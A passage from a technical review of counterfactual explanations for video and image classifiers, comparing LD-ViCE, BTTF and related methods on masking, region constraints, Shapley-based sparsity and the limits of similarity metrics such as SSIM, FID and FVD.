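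Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts an ejection fraction of 58 for the original video, 52 for its autoencoder copy and the target of 35 for the edit. Compression alone then accounts for 6 points of the 23-point drop. A difference map against the original would show the lost detail as a faint haze, which most readers would dismiss as noise. A map against the unguided reconstruction would not show this loss, as with the chest X-rays.

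The lost detail also affects the guidance, because LD-ViCE always runs the classifier on decoded videos and so computes its gradients from the prediction for a smoothed video. Some of the guided changes may only compensate for how compression changed the prediction.

### What the text prompt contributes

Varshney and colleagues tested the prompt's effect by leaving it empty. On the heart videos, the average error was 0.29 points with or without the prompt, and the similarity scores were the same to two decimals. On the emotion videos, every edit still reached its target class, and FVD rose only from 28.1 to 29.3. Leaving out the fine-tuning raised FVD more, to 35.5. They had kept the prompt's influence low by using a text-guidance scale of 1.0.

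These results show that the classifier's gradient can change the label without the prompt, but the prompt may still affect what the edits change. Two sets of edits can have the same flip rate and average similarity even if one reddens noses and the other lowers eyebrows. A direct check would edit each clip with and without the prompt, from the same starting noise, and compare the two results. If noses reddened only with the prompt, the redness would be little evidence of what the classifier uses.

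### Requesting no change

An editor that receives a request for no change should return the video it was given. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned this requirement into a test for images, which they call composition. They describe an image $x$ by attributes $a$ that helped to cause it. A counterfactual model $g$ takes the image, its present attributes and the desired ones. If the desired attributes equal the present ones, a perfect model returns $x$, so the test measures the distance

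$$\mathrm{composition}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\;g^{(m)}(x,a,a)\big),$$

where $d$ could be the sum of absolute pixel differences and $m$ is the number of times the model processes its own output. Repetition exposes systematic damage. A single pass may soften a texture too slightly for anyone to notice, while ten passes may erase it.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that, for models built around an autoencoder, composition essentially measures how well they reconstruct their input. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version, which checks whether a sequence of edits gives the same result by different routes. *CEPAE* (2026) uses Monteiro and colleagues' measures for time series.

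The unguided reconstruction in LD-ViCE comes close to a composition test, but Varshney and colleagues report it as pictures rather than as a distance from the original video. A fuller test would keep the guidance on and set the target to the model's present prediction, which is 58 in the invented heart example. Compression would lower the prediction to 52, and the guidance would then change the video to bring it back up. The difference map would show the changes from both steps, although the target called for no change. Such a target is harder to set for emotion classes, because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the confidence in the present class towards 100%. Using the classifier's original scores as the target would avoid that.

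*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition but is useless. It would also score perfectly on reversibility, which measures whether an edit followed by its reverse restores the original. A composition score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether requested changes succeed, such as the flip rate.

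*D'ARTAGNAN* (Reynaud, Vlontzos and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparable figure for video. Its generator takes a heart ultrasound and an ejection fraction and produces the video the patient might have had with that ejection fraction. Similarity to the original was measured with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM was 0.82 when the requested ejection fraction was the patient's own and 0.79 when it was different, so most of the difference from the original appeared even when no change was requested. The small gap makes the generator look somewhat better than it is, because the edited videos missed the requested ejection fraction by 15.7 points on average, and some of them probably changed too little.

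### Generators without the classifier's guidance

D'ARTAGNAN uses a model that predicts the ejection fraction, but mainly during training. Reynaud and colleagues trained this predictor first and then froze it. When the generator produced a video for a different ejection fraction, its training loss included the predictor's error. At test time, they generated 100 versions from different random noise and kept the one with the prediction closest to the request, without using gradients to adjust the individual edit. They were also asking about the patient's heart, so they had no reason to show only what the predictor relies on.

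Reynaud's later diffusion method, from *Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis* (2023), uses the model being explained only to evaluate the finished video, according to Varshney and colleagues. It generates that video from one randomly selected frame and the desired clinical attributes. The three versions they list had an SSIM with the original video of between 0.48 and 0.53, compared with 0.75 for LD-ViCE. The lower similarity is unsurprising because the method receives only one frame of the original.

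The largest of those versions still followed the requested ejection fractions closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 means a perfect match. A generator can therefore make a video that gets the right prediction using only what it learned in training about how weak and strong hearts look. Getting that prediction from the target model doesn't show that the model influenced any of the changes. The main advantage of LD-ViCE and BTTF over the earlier generators is that the target model does influence the changes they make.

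### How BTTF searches for an edit

BTTF uses Wan-I2V, a model that turns a still image into a video. The model receives the first frame of the original video as a compressed latent and as a set of image features. It then removes noise without adding randomness, so for a given first frame, the starting noise determines the video. Wang and colleagues search for a starting noise that produces a video classified as the target label.

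They begin with random noise and an inversion stage. The generator turns the noise into a clean latent $\hat z_0$ in a single denoising step, and the method adjusts the noise to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_I=\lVert \hat z_0-\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\mathrm{f}})\rVert_1,$$

the sum of absolute differences from the latent of the original video. The search for a counterfactual thus starts near the original.

In the second stage, BTTF decodes the generated latent, runs the target classifier on the video and adjusts the starting noise to reduce

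$$\mathcal{L}_C=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\hat x),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S(\hat x,x_{\mathrm{f}}).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy and $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the style loss, which compares colour statistics. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100,000. Without the style loss, picture quality deteriorated badly. The search starts with one denoising step and increases to 15, with 100 adjustments at each stage, or 1,500 in total. Editing a four-second video takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

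Besides using a class-neutral prompt, BTTF passes its gradient through the whole denoising process back to the starting noise, which avoids LD-ViCE's mismatch between the correction and the denoiser's next step. But the generator's training can still introduce unrelated movement. For the action and Shape-Moving classifiers, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the classifier's training videos. If people in those videos often step sideways when they cheer, the generator may add the step along with the cheering.

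The search procedure can introduce other unnecessary changes. Inversion fits the noise to a generator that uses one denoising step, but the finished video uses 15, and the same noise can give a somewhat different video when the number of steps changes. The published algorithm also completes all 1,500 adjustments even if the label flips earlier, and the later ones may only raise a confidence that was already high enough.

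### An extra step to the right

BTTF's stray changes can be very different from noise. When Wang and colleagues left out inversion, the edit from "salute" to "cheer" introduced a sidestep that was smooth, physically possible and consistent from frame to frame. A filter that removes flicker or small pixel changes wouldn't catch it, because a body in a new position produces large changes that last for many frames.

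Wang and colleagues conclude that inversion suppresses unnecessary changes. The example supports this, but it is a single video. The equal confidence with and without the sidestep is also weaker evidence than it looks, because confidence can't exceed 1. When two edits both score 0.98, a real contribution from the sidestep could be hard to see. The arms may also move differently in the two versions, so a cleaner comparison would keep the arm movement the same and remove only the sidestep.

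A composition test might also miss the actor's sidestep. If the request were "salute", he could stay where he was and the editor would pass. The sidestep may appear only when the search has to find a video of cheering, because many such videos start from the same first frame and the classifier's loss does not depend on whether he cheers on the spot or a step to the right.

Researchers rely partly on judgement to decide how strongly inversion holds an edit near the original. Wang and colleagues use 40 inversion rounds for emotions and none for Shape-Moving. For actions, they choose between 0 and 40 by hand, using fewer rounds when the original and target actions seem very different. An edit from "salute" to "hugging" may therefore be held less closely to the original than one from "salute" to "cheer". This is reasonable, because holding an edit too close to the original could prevent the required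 movement, but the amount of irrelevant movement may then depend on how similar a researcher considers the two actions to be.

### Keeping the layout or changing the movement

LD-ViCE is less likely to produce a sidestep, because its partly noised latent still contains the layout of every original frame. But that layout also makes it harder to change movement, which the explanation may require. Wang and colleagues argue that the late, low-noise stages of diffusion mostly form local texture, so it is hard to alter an action with a method that starts there.

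They tested this on Shape-Moving with three simpler editors that apply the classifier's gradient during denoising. The one that starts from half-noised videos resembles LD-ViCE, but none of the three is LD-ViCE itself.

| Editor | Flip rate | SSIM | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame edited separately | 0.28 | 0.90 | 160 | 2,072 |
| Whole video, starting half-noised | 1.00 | 0.95 | 145 | 1,796 |
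| Whole video, starting from full noise | 1.00 | 0.94 | 68 | 682 |
| BTTF | 0.97 | 0.95 | 27 | 250 |

The half-noised editor flipped every label and matched BTTF's SSIM, but its FVD was about seven times as high. Its videos differed from normal Shape-Moving clips in some way that SSIM hardly detects. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument, although the scores don't show whether the object changed direction. If it didn't, the classifier responded to something other than the movement that defines the class.

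### Appearance changes more easily than dynamics

Video editors outside this field have a similar difficulty with movement. In *PhyCoVE*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent editors on 533 physical changes, such as removing a support, making an object heavier or adding water to a mug. Each case has a target video showing what should happen, made by simulation or, in 25 cases, by filming the changed scene. The editors follow written instructions and receive no signal from a classifier.

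The researchers track quantities such as an object's final position or the length of its path, and calculate how much of the required change the editor produced:

$$\mathrm{CF}=\frac{\langle q_{\mathrm{gen}}-q_{\mathrm{src}},\;q_{\mathrm{tgt}}-q_{\mathrm{src}}\rangle}{\lVert q_{\mathrm{tgt}}-q_{\mathrm{src}}\rVert^2}.$$

The three values of $q$ come from the generated, source and target videos. If a ball should stop 70 pixels further to the right and the editor moves its stopping point by 10, the score is 10/70, or about 0.14. The best editor averaged 0.134. Wan 3.0, a later model in the series that BTTF uses, scored 0.113.

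The editors did best at removing objects. In the simulated removals, six of the seven editors scored at least 0.89 on the removed object but only between −0.08 and 0.09 on the other objects. In one edit, a toy car stayed afloat after its float was removed. When the instruction concerned a physical quantity, such as mass or flow rate, no editor scored above 0.019. In one video, the editor changed the colour of the wine instead of its flow rate.

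The seven editors also often removed objects too early. They each attempted nine removals that should have happened partway through the video, and in 44 of the 63 resulting videos the object disappeared too soon. In a counterfactual edit, this error would make the difference map show changes in the early frames that may have nothing to do with the new label.

These results don't transfer directly to LD-ViCE or BTTF, which optimise each edit against a classifier, and BTTF did reverse the movement of simple shapes. But they suggest that edits may favour whatever the generator changes most easily. If a classifier responds to both the speed of a pour and the colour of the liquid, and the generator changes colour more easily, the edits will tend to change colour. That would change the classifier's output, but the difference map would understate how much the classifier relies on speed.

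Similarity scores won't reveal the problem. The unedited source video scored higher than all seven editors on SSIM and two other measures of similarity to the target, because most of the frame should stay the same. Yue and colleagues got better movement by reconstructing the scene and simulating its physics. Their method scored 0.481 on ten cases with simple rigid objects, where none of the seven editors exceeded 0.145, but it handles only certain materials and motions.

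## Masks that confine the edit, and what they cost

Researchers confine a counterfactual edit in two main ways. Some edit the whole picture, then restore the original wherever the edit changed little. Others choose a region and let the generator edit only that. LD-ViCE provides video results for the first approach, but the evidence for the second comes from still images.

### Restoring the original after the edit

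Varshney and colleagues add a refinement to LD-ViCE that is meant to remove changes caused by the diffusion process. It has three steps:

1. Add up the colour differences between the guided edit and the unguided reconstruction at each pixel, as for a difference map.
2. Mark the pixels where this sum exceeds a threshold.
3. Keep the edit at the marked pixels and restore the original video everywhere else.

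If $M$ is 1 at the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, the result is

$$x_{\mathrm{mask}}=M\odot x_{\mathrm{cf}}+(1-M)\odot x_{\mathrm{f}},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. This threshold mask costs little time. A heart edit takes 8 seconds with it and 7 without.

The first step cancels changes that the generator makes without the classifier, but the third step uses the original video. The table shows how the procedure treats three invented grey pixels at a threshold of 0.10.

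| Pixel | Original | Unguided reconstruction | Guided edit | Summed difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.62 (edit) |
| Cheek | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 (original) |
| Curtain | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.50 (original) |

The mask correctly returns the curtain to its original value. The mouth pixel passes the threshold and keeps its total change of 0.12, but 0.04 of that is reconstruction error that the generator would have added anyway. The mask removes the cheek pixel's entire change, including the 0.02 that came from the classifier's guidance as well as the 0.04 of reconstruction error.

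The threshold selects changes by their size, not by their effect on the classifier. In the earlier four-region example, it kept a useless change to the microphone and discarded a change to the wall that the flip needed. Masking would make the difference maps look cleaner with any classifier, because it restores the original video at every pixel below the threshold. Cleaner maps are therefore not evidence for what Varshney and colleagues write about them, that "only salient, class-discriminative modifications remain". One has to run the classifier on the masked video to find out whether the removed changes mattered.

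### How many flips the mask undoes

Varshney and colleagues did run it, on 7,847 test face videos from FERV39k. The table adds LPIPS, which compares frames using features from a trained image network and is 0 for identical frames. Lower is better for LPIPS, FID and FVD.

| Threshold (faces) | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 4.19 | 28.1 |
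| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 7.86 | 47.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 11.8 | 57.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 10.5 | 44.7 |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 8.61 | 32.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 6.45 | 19.8 |

They chose a threshold of 0.10, at which about 1,650 of the edits no longer get their intended label. Some of the small changes that the mask removed from those videos had evidently been affecting the classifier's output, and Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold "also removes some classifier-relevant changes". If colour values run from 0 to 1, a summed change of 0.10 over three channels averages about 0.033 per channel, or 8 to 9 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

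In the other 79% of videos, the classifier still gave the flipped label after masking, so the changes that the mask removed weren't necessary for the flip. Some of the changes that the mask kept may not have been necessary either.

For the 1,288 heart videos, $R^2$ and the average error compare the model's predictions with the requested ejection fractions.

| Threshold (hearts) | $R^2$ | Average error (points) | SSIM | LPIPS | FVD |
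|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 412 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 157 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 101 |
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 4.34 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 75.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 59.9 |

Here they chose 0.02 and describe the loss of accuracy as slight. The average error grew about tenfold, so "slight" is generous, although the error is still below the 3.77 points of the best earlier diffusion method in their comparison.

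In the heart videos, applying a mask with a threshold of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 multiplied the error by six, although that threshold amounts to less than one brightness step in each channel. At the pixels below the threshold, the mask removes a tiny guided change, but it also restores fine detail that the autoencoder had lost, and this detail affects the heart model's predictions. Some of the added error may therefore come from the restored detail, so the heart videos are weaker evidence that small guided changes matter than the faces are.

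A small modification would separate the two effects. Outside the mask, one could insert the unguided reconstruction instead of the original:

$$x_{\mathrm{control}}=M\odot x_{\mathrm{cf}}+(1-M)\odot x_{\mathrm{den}},$$

where $x_{\mathrm{den}}$ is the unguided reconstruction. The lost detail would then stay lost, and the only thing to disappear would be guided changes below the threshold. If the error still rose from 0.29 to 1.75, those changes would be responsible, apart from any effect of the joins between the two videos.

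### Why a light mask can be worse than none

On the faces, low thresholds made several scores worse. FVD doubled from 28.1 without a mask to 57.4 at a threshold of 0.03, and FID nearly tripled. At 0.10, FID was still worse than without a mask.

This is odd, because masking either keeps a pixel's edited value or restores the original exactly, so no pixel can end up further from the original than it was in the unmasked edit. Yet at a threshold of 0.01, LPIPS rose from 0.18 to 0.21, which means the masked frames were less similar to the originals in the network features that LPIPS compares. The increase must come from how the restored and edited pixels combine.

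The mask's hard edges are one possible cause. Each pixel comes entirely from either the edited video or the original, so skin slightly smoothed by the decoder can sit directly beside the sharper grain of the original. At a low threshold, the mask probably consists of many scattered specks, each with its own edge. Raising the threshold leaves fewer specks, and the edges matter less. The heart videos don't show the problem, perhaps because restoring the lost detail improved them more than the edges harmed them.

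Flicker could contribute too, because the method calculates the mask separately for each frame, so a pixel near the threshold can switch in and out of the mask. In the face videos, the similarity between neighbouring frames fell slightly, from 0.96 to between 0.93 and 0.94. But flicker can't explain everything, because LPIPS and FID, which measure single frames, also got worse. Varshney and colleagues didn't test either cause. A simple first test would be to blur the edges of the mask and measure again.

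### Keeping the classifier involved

If a mask applied at the end removes a change needed to flip the label, nothing in the procedure makes up for the loss. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) raises this problem for an earlier image method that repaints part of the picture after the edit, since the repainting could change the label back.

FastDiME builds the mask during generation, using the classifier's gradient to determine which pixels may change and keeping the rest close to the original. The paper that introduced the method claims that this ensures valid counterfactuals, which is nearly right. In a later comparison on celebrity faces, where the task was to change the apparent age or add or remove a smile, three versions of FastDiME changed the classifier's decision in 98.6% to 99.4% of cases.

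FastDiME was designed to remove shortcuts from images, and the paper justifies the mask by noting that shortcuts tend to be highly localised. A mask that favours small regions suits a ruler beside a skin lesion or a label in the corner of an X-ray, but it makes a colour cast or a change in lighting harder to find. The same is true of movement, which can be a shortcut in video, as with the people who step backwards in the "kicking" clips. The newer *MaskDiME* (2026) keeps the general approach of adapting the edited region during generation, and reports running at more than 30 times the speed of its baseline.

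*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses two rounds of editing. In the first round, an optimiser changes the image's latent without any mask until the label flips or it reaches 25 steps. The method adds up the classifier's gradients from those steps, then blurs and thresholds the total to get a soft-edged mask. The second round makes a new edit within the masked part of the latent and stops when the label flips or after 500 steps.

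On 100 images from a zebra and sorrel horse task, the mask lowered the flip rate from 100% to 99% and raised a score for similarity to the original from 0.74 to 0.95. On faces, LD-ViCE's mask lost 21% of the flips for a similar gain in cleanliness. The two results involve different data, classifiers and measures of similarity, so they aren't directly comparable. But the difference makes sense, because when the mask is in place during the edit, the optimiser can make a larger change inside the region to compensate for what it can't change outside.

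This compensation also changes what the edit looks like. Suppose a faint change across the whole picture would have flipped the classifier's decision. A method that may edit only the face has to make a stronger change there, and the result will suggest that the classifier responds to clear facial features. That may be true of the confined edit but a poor description of what would have flipped the decision without the mask.

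### Choosing the region beforehand

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, make the most direct argument for confining the edit to a region chosen in advance. In their example, an earlier method edits a photograph of a jay until the classifier labels it a bulbul, another bird. The edit changes the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Nobody can tell from the result which of these changes produced the new label.

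Their solution is to allow changes only inside a region $R$, with the rest of the image fixed exactly:

$$(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x^{*}.$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the original image and $R$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The generator fills in the region using the surrounding picture as context, and the classifier's gradient steers the content it generates. One edit can then change only the jay's head, and another only its body. If the classifier labels the head-only edit "bulbul", the new head must have caused the change in label, since no other pixel differs.

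A user can draw the region by hand. The automatic version starts from Integrated Gradients saliency scores, which are scattered across the image, so Sobieski and colleagues divide the image into square cells, add up the absolute values of the scores in each cell and keep the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. In one example with cells of 16 by 16 pixels and a share of 5%, the region covers a squirrel's head. The compact shape is easy to interpret, but it comes partly from the grid.

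On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Sobieski and colleagues report FID scores up to four times better than earlier methods, with flip rates at least as high. On celebrity faces, their flip rates were between 98.9% and 99.8%. Evidently, an optimiser can still change the classifier's prediction when most of the image is kept unchanged.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) choose the region with ScoreCAM, a class activation method that produces a heat map for one class. Their method, ECED, computes the heat map for the image's original label and marks every pixel scoring above 0.5 as foreground. A diffusion model then edits the foreground, while ECED sets the classifier's gradient to zero in the background.

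Removing part of the gradient doesn't turn it in the wrong direction. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ is the version with zeros in the background, then

$$u\cdot v=\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

because the entries that remain are the same in both. The angle between them is below 90 degrees unless $v$ is zero, so a small enough step still moves the classifier towards the target. It may not move far enough, however. In a test on 100 images, raising the heat-map threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the foreground smaller and reduced the flip rate from 100% to 95%. With the larger foreground, every image had its new label after about 40 rounds. With the smaller one, the average image needed almost all of the 100 rounds.

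ECED keeps the background only approximately fixed, because the diffusion model works on a latent and the decoder redraws the whole picture. Luu and colleagues reduce this change by fine-tuning the decoder and adjusting the background latent for each image, but the finished edits still had a mean squared error of 0.0081 in the background. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 0.09, which would be visible on a sensitive difference map. They judge the background essentially unaltered to the eye, but a classifier might still respond to the difference, so a flip in ECED is slightly weaker evidence than a flip with the background fixed exactly.

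The choice of heat map also determines which changes the method can find. ECED's heat map marks the evidence for the original label, so if a furrowed brow made a face look angry, ECED would allow an edit there. It might not allow reddening around the nose if the nose contributed nothing to "angry", even though the reddening could help produce "sad". The two-round method can find such places because its first round follows the classifier's gradient towards the new label.

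### Replacing parts without a generator

An edit can avoid a generator's stray changes by taking its replacement parts from real images. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) replace regions of one bird photograph with regions from photographs of another species until the classifier's prediction changes. They require each region and its replacement to show the same body part.

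In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) build on this method with WSAE-Net. To choose the region, they multiply a class activation map by an outline of the bird or dog from the segmentation tool SAM. This multiplication removes the background completely.

The method replaces cells in a coarse grid of features from a late layer of the network. Each cell describes roughly one patch of the photograph, and the method replaces one cell at a time, leaving the others unchanged. This avoids reconstruction error but produces no edited photograph. A cell in a late layer also contains information from well beyond its own patch, so the red outline on the photograph shows only approximately where the change was made.

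Zhang and colleagues measured how often the exchanged cells contained annotated body parts, such as a beak or a wing. On bird images with one standard classifier, 61.9% did, compared with 60.3% for Vandenhende and colleagues' method. The number of replacements needed for a flip fell from 3.2 to 3.0. Both improvements are small, and the body-part score measures plausibility. If a classifier recognised seabirds by the water behind them, a flip would need replacements in the background. Those would lower the score, and WSAE-Net rules them out.

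Zhang and colleagues also used the same annotations to help choose the region, by giving SAM the positions of the body parts as prompts, so the region probably contains body parts fairly often. The effect may be modest, since leaving out the SAM mask in their tests lowered the score by 0.4 to 3.7 points, depending on which earlier method they combined with their additions.

### When the saliency map chooses the region

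A more general circularity affects every method that uses a saliency map to restrict where it edits. Suppose a saliency map marks a cat's face, and the method allows changes only there. The difference map will then be bright on the face and dark elsewhere even if the saliency map is wrong, so it can't confirm that the classifier relies on the face.

Luu and colleagues come close to making this mistake. To check whether the classifier used the edited details, they ran ScoreCAM again on several finished edits, this time for the new label, and found that it highlighted the changed features. The check has some value, because ScoreCAM could have highlighted something else in the new image. But if ScoreCAM tends to mark prominent objects regardless of what the classifier uses, it will mark the cat's face both times.

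A test of the saliency map that doesn't depend on the finished edit would be more convincing. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* includes one, pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of their score and measures how the classifier responds. Lower results are better. On the zebra and sorrel images, the map from the paper's method scored 0.05, and the eight other saliency methods scored between 0.07 and 0.20. On bird images, it scored 48.09, slightly worse than two class activation methods at 41.61 and 45.95. Pixel flipping has problems too, since removing pixels creates unnatural images.

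The edit is still informative despite the circularity. If the method fixed everything outside the region and the label still flipped, then new content in that region was enough to change the answer in that picture. This holds however the region was chosen, even at random. An unconfined edit doesn't show that any one of its parts is enough.

Flipping the classifier's decision by editing only the masked region doesn't show that the region is special, because editing many other regions may also flip it. In the zebra and sorrel test, a mask based on Integrated Gradients failed to confine the change to a small area, yet its flip rate was 100%, compared with 99% for the paper's own mask. The flip rate therefore couldn't be used to distinguish a good mask from a poor one. A fair comparison would also test other regions of the same size, including some that the saliency map scores low.

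The flip also doesn't show what the original decision depended on. Suppose the classifier recognised the jay mainly from the copyright caption, perhaps because one photographer took most of the jay pictures in its training data. A saliency map that wrongly marked the head would restrict the edit to the head, and the optimiser could probably still find a new head that changed the label to "bulbul". The edit would look sensible, but the explanation would no longer include the caption, which the unconfined edit had at least altered.

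Hand-drawn regions are more useful here because they can test a specific suspicion. One could confine the edit to the caption and see whether the label ever flips. For the face video with the altered microphone, one could allow changes only to the microphone. If a thorough search failed to flip the label, the case for a microphone shortcut would be much weaker. If the label did flip, someone would have to examine the edit closely, since an optimiser can sometimes flip a label with patterns that have little to do with microphones.

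Choosing the region in advance is also harder for video because things move. A region based on the original clip of a person saluting might cover both arms, but an edit towards "cheer" has to raise them into what was background. A fixed region would either block that movement or have to cover every place an arm might go. LD-ViCE avoids this problem by calculating its mask from the finished edit, and the image methods don't face it.

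### Keeping the changes that contribute

One can also select changes by their contribution to the new answer, rather than by their size or place. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) does this with a method called COLA, which takes a counterfactual made by another method and tries to get the same effect with fewer changes.

COLA scores each change with a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among players who produced it together. Here the players are the $d$ features of the input. For any group of features $S$, the method gives those features their original values, leaves the others at their counterfactual values and runs the model. Let $v(S)$ be the resulting difference from the model's output for the full counterfactual. The score of feature $k$ is

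$$\phi_k=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{k\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. In words, the method restores feature $k$ in many different combinations of the other features and averages the effect. COLA then draws a set number of changes at random, with larger absolute scores giving better chances, and restores everything else.

In the four-region example, this would correctly give the microphone a score of zero and keep the mouth and the wall. Interactions are harder to handle, because different cases can produce the same scores. If the label flips only when both the mouth and the nose change, each change gets half the credit by symmetry, but each would also get half if either change alone were enough. The scores therefore don't show whether to keep one change or both, and one has to run the model on the reduced counterfactual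 to find out. COLA also ignores the sign of the scores, so a change that works strongly against the new answer has a good chance of being kept.

In tests reported by You and colleagues, COLA got the full effect with 26% to 45% of the original changes. The tests used four tabular datasets and no images or video. The datasets cover credit applications, hotel bookings, reoffending and home-equity loans, and have between 9 and 29 features each. COLA needed about 3.1 changed features per case for credit applications, or 45% of the changes in the original counterfactual, and about 4.4 for hotel bookings, or 26%. Each percentage is an average over four combinations of model and counterfactual method. The "effect" compares the model's outputs for a whole group of cases, so it isn't quite the same as a flip rate.

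One of their comparisons bears on saliency maps. Two of the alternatives scored features against typical values from the training data and ignored the counterfactual. Neither reached the full effect on any of the four datasets. You and colleagues conclude that the features that matter in general may not be the ones whose change matters for a particular counterfactual. ECED and the automatic version of Sobieski and colleagues' method both choose regions from the original image's saliency scores, before any edit exists. Results from tabular data can't establish whether this is a mistake for images, but the zebra and sorrel test suggests the same problem. In that test, the mask based on gradients from a first edit gave a similarity score of 0.95, and the one based on Integrated Gradients gave 0.79.

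You et al. also warn against reading their scores as causal effects, although they describe $v(S)$ in one theorem as the effect of setting certain features. The two statements are compatible if the theorem is about the model and the warning is about the world. Changing "income" in a table can change a model's output, but it does not show what would happen if the applicant earned more. Explaining a video classifier requires only the claim about the model.

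Applying COLA to video would mean grouping the pixels first. A heart clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels has about 200,000 pixel positions, and an exact Shapley value requires a model run for every combination of features. With eight regions, such as the ventricle's walls and the surrounding tissue, there are only 256 combinations. But someone has to draw the regions, and a region that contains one useful change and one useless change gets a single score for both. The combinations would also mix original and edited pixels. A proof in the COLA paper guarantees that the reduced counterfactuals are no further from the original than the full ones. LD-ViCE's masked faces were also no further from the original, but they got worse on three measures of image quality at low thresholds. If joins between regions affect the classifier as well, the Shapley values will include that effect.

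## Why a small change is not proof of a relevant one

Masking makes an edit more similar to the original video, and papers report that similarity with a few standard scores, none of which involves the target classifier. A method can therefore score very well while changing the wrong things, and an attack that adds only faint noise scores best of all.

### What the usual scores compare

SSIM compares each edited frame with the original frame at the same position in the video. With $\mu$ for mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ for variance and $\sigma_{\mathrm{f,cf}}$ for the covariance of the two frames, Wang and colleagues write it as

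$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_{\mathrm f}\,\mu_{\mathrm{cf}}+C_1)(2\sigma_{\mathrm{f,cf}}+C_2)}{(\mu_{\mathrm f}^2+\mu_{\mathrm{cf}}^2+C_1)(\sigma_{\mathrm f}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{cf}}^2+C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a video is the average over its frames.

LPIPS also compares matching frames, but it adds up the distances between their features in several layers $l$ of an image network:

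$$\mathrm{LPIPS}=\sum_l w_l\,\big\lVert \phi_l(x_{\mathrm f})-\phi_l(x_{\mathrm{cf}})\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The weights $w_l$ come from training. Wang and colleagues use AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the network.

FID compares two whole collections of frames. It extracts features from every frame with another image network, Inception-V3, summarises each collection by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

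$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

with $r$ for the real frames and $g$ for the generated ones. Because it compares collections, FID would stay the same if someone shuffled the edits so that each sat beside the wrong original. FVD applies the same formula to features from a video network, so it can register unnatural movement.

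The temporal consistency score of Varshney and colleagues looks only at the edit. They pass each frame through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which turns the frame into a list of numbers $e_t$. They then average the cosine similarity of neighbouring frames:

$$\mathrm{Temp}=\frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{t=1}^{F-1}\cos(e_t,e_{t+1}).$$

A video that repeats one frame gets a perfect 1. The score hardly separates the versions of LD-ViCE, with or without a mask.

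The flip rate is the only common score that uses the target classifier, and it depends only on the final label. An unedited copy of the original video scores perfectly on SSIM, LPIPS, FID and FVD when the originals are the reference, and fails only on the flip rate.

Restoring original pixels raises SSIM whether or not they were the right ones to restore, because software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. A window that matches the original exactly scores 1. Suppose a frame has ten equal patches and the edit scores 0.80 in each. Restoring any three of them raises the average to 0.86, whether they contain a microphone the classifier ignores or the mouth whose edit flipped the prediction. On faces, LD-ViCE's mask raised SSIM but undid about a fifth of the flips.

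### An attack with better scores than the explanation

Wang and colleagues found no publicly available method for video counterfactuals, so they compared BTTF with PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack on classifiers. PGD computes the classifier's gradient for every pixel value and moves all the values slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer. It then scales the total change back if it exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats these steps. PGD uses no generator, so nothing pushes the result towards natural-looking movement.

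On the emotion classifier, PGD won every column:

| Method | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
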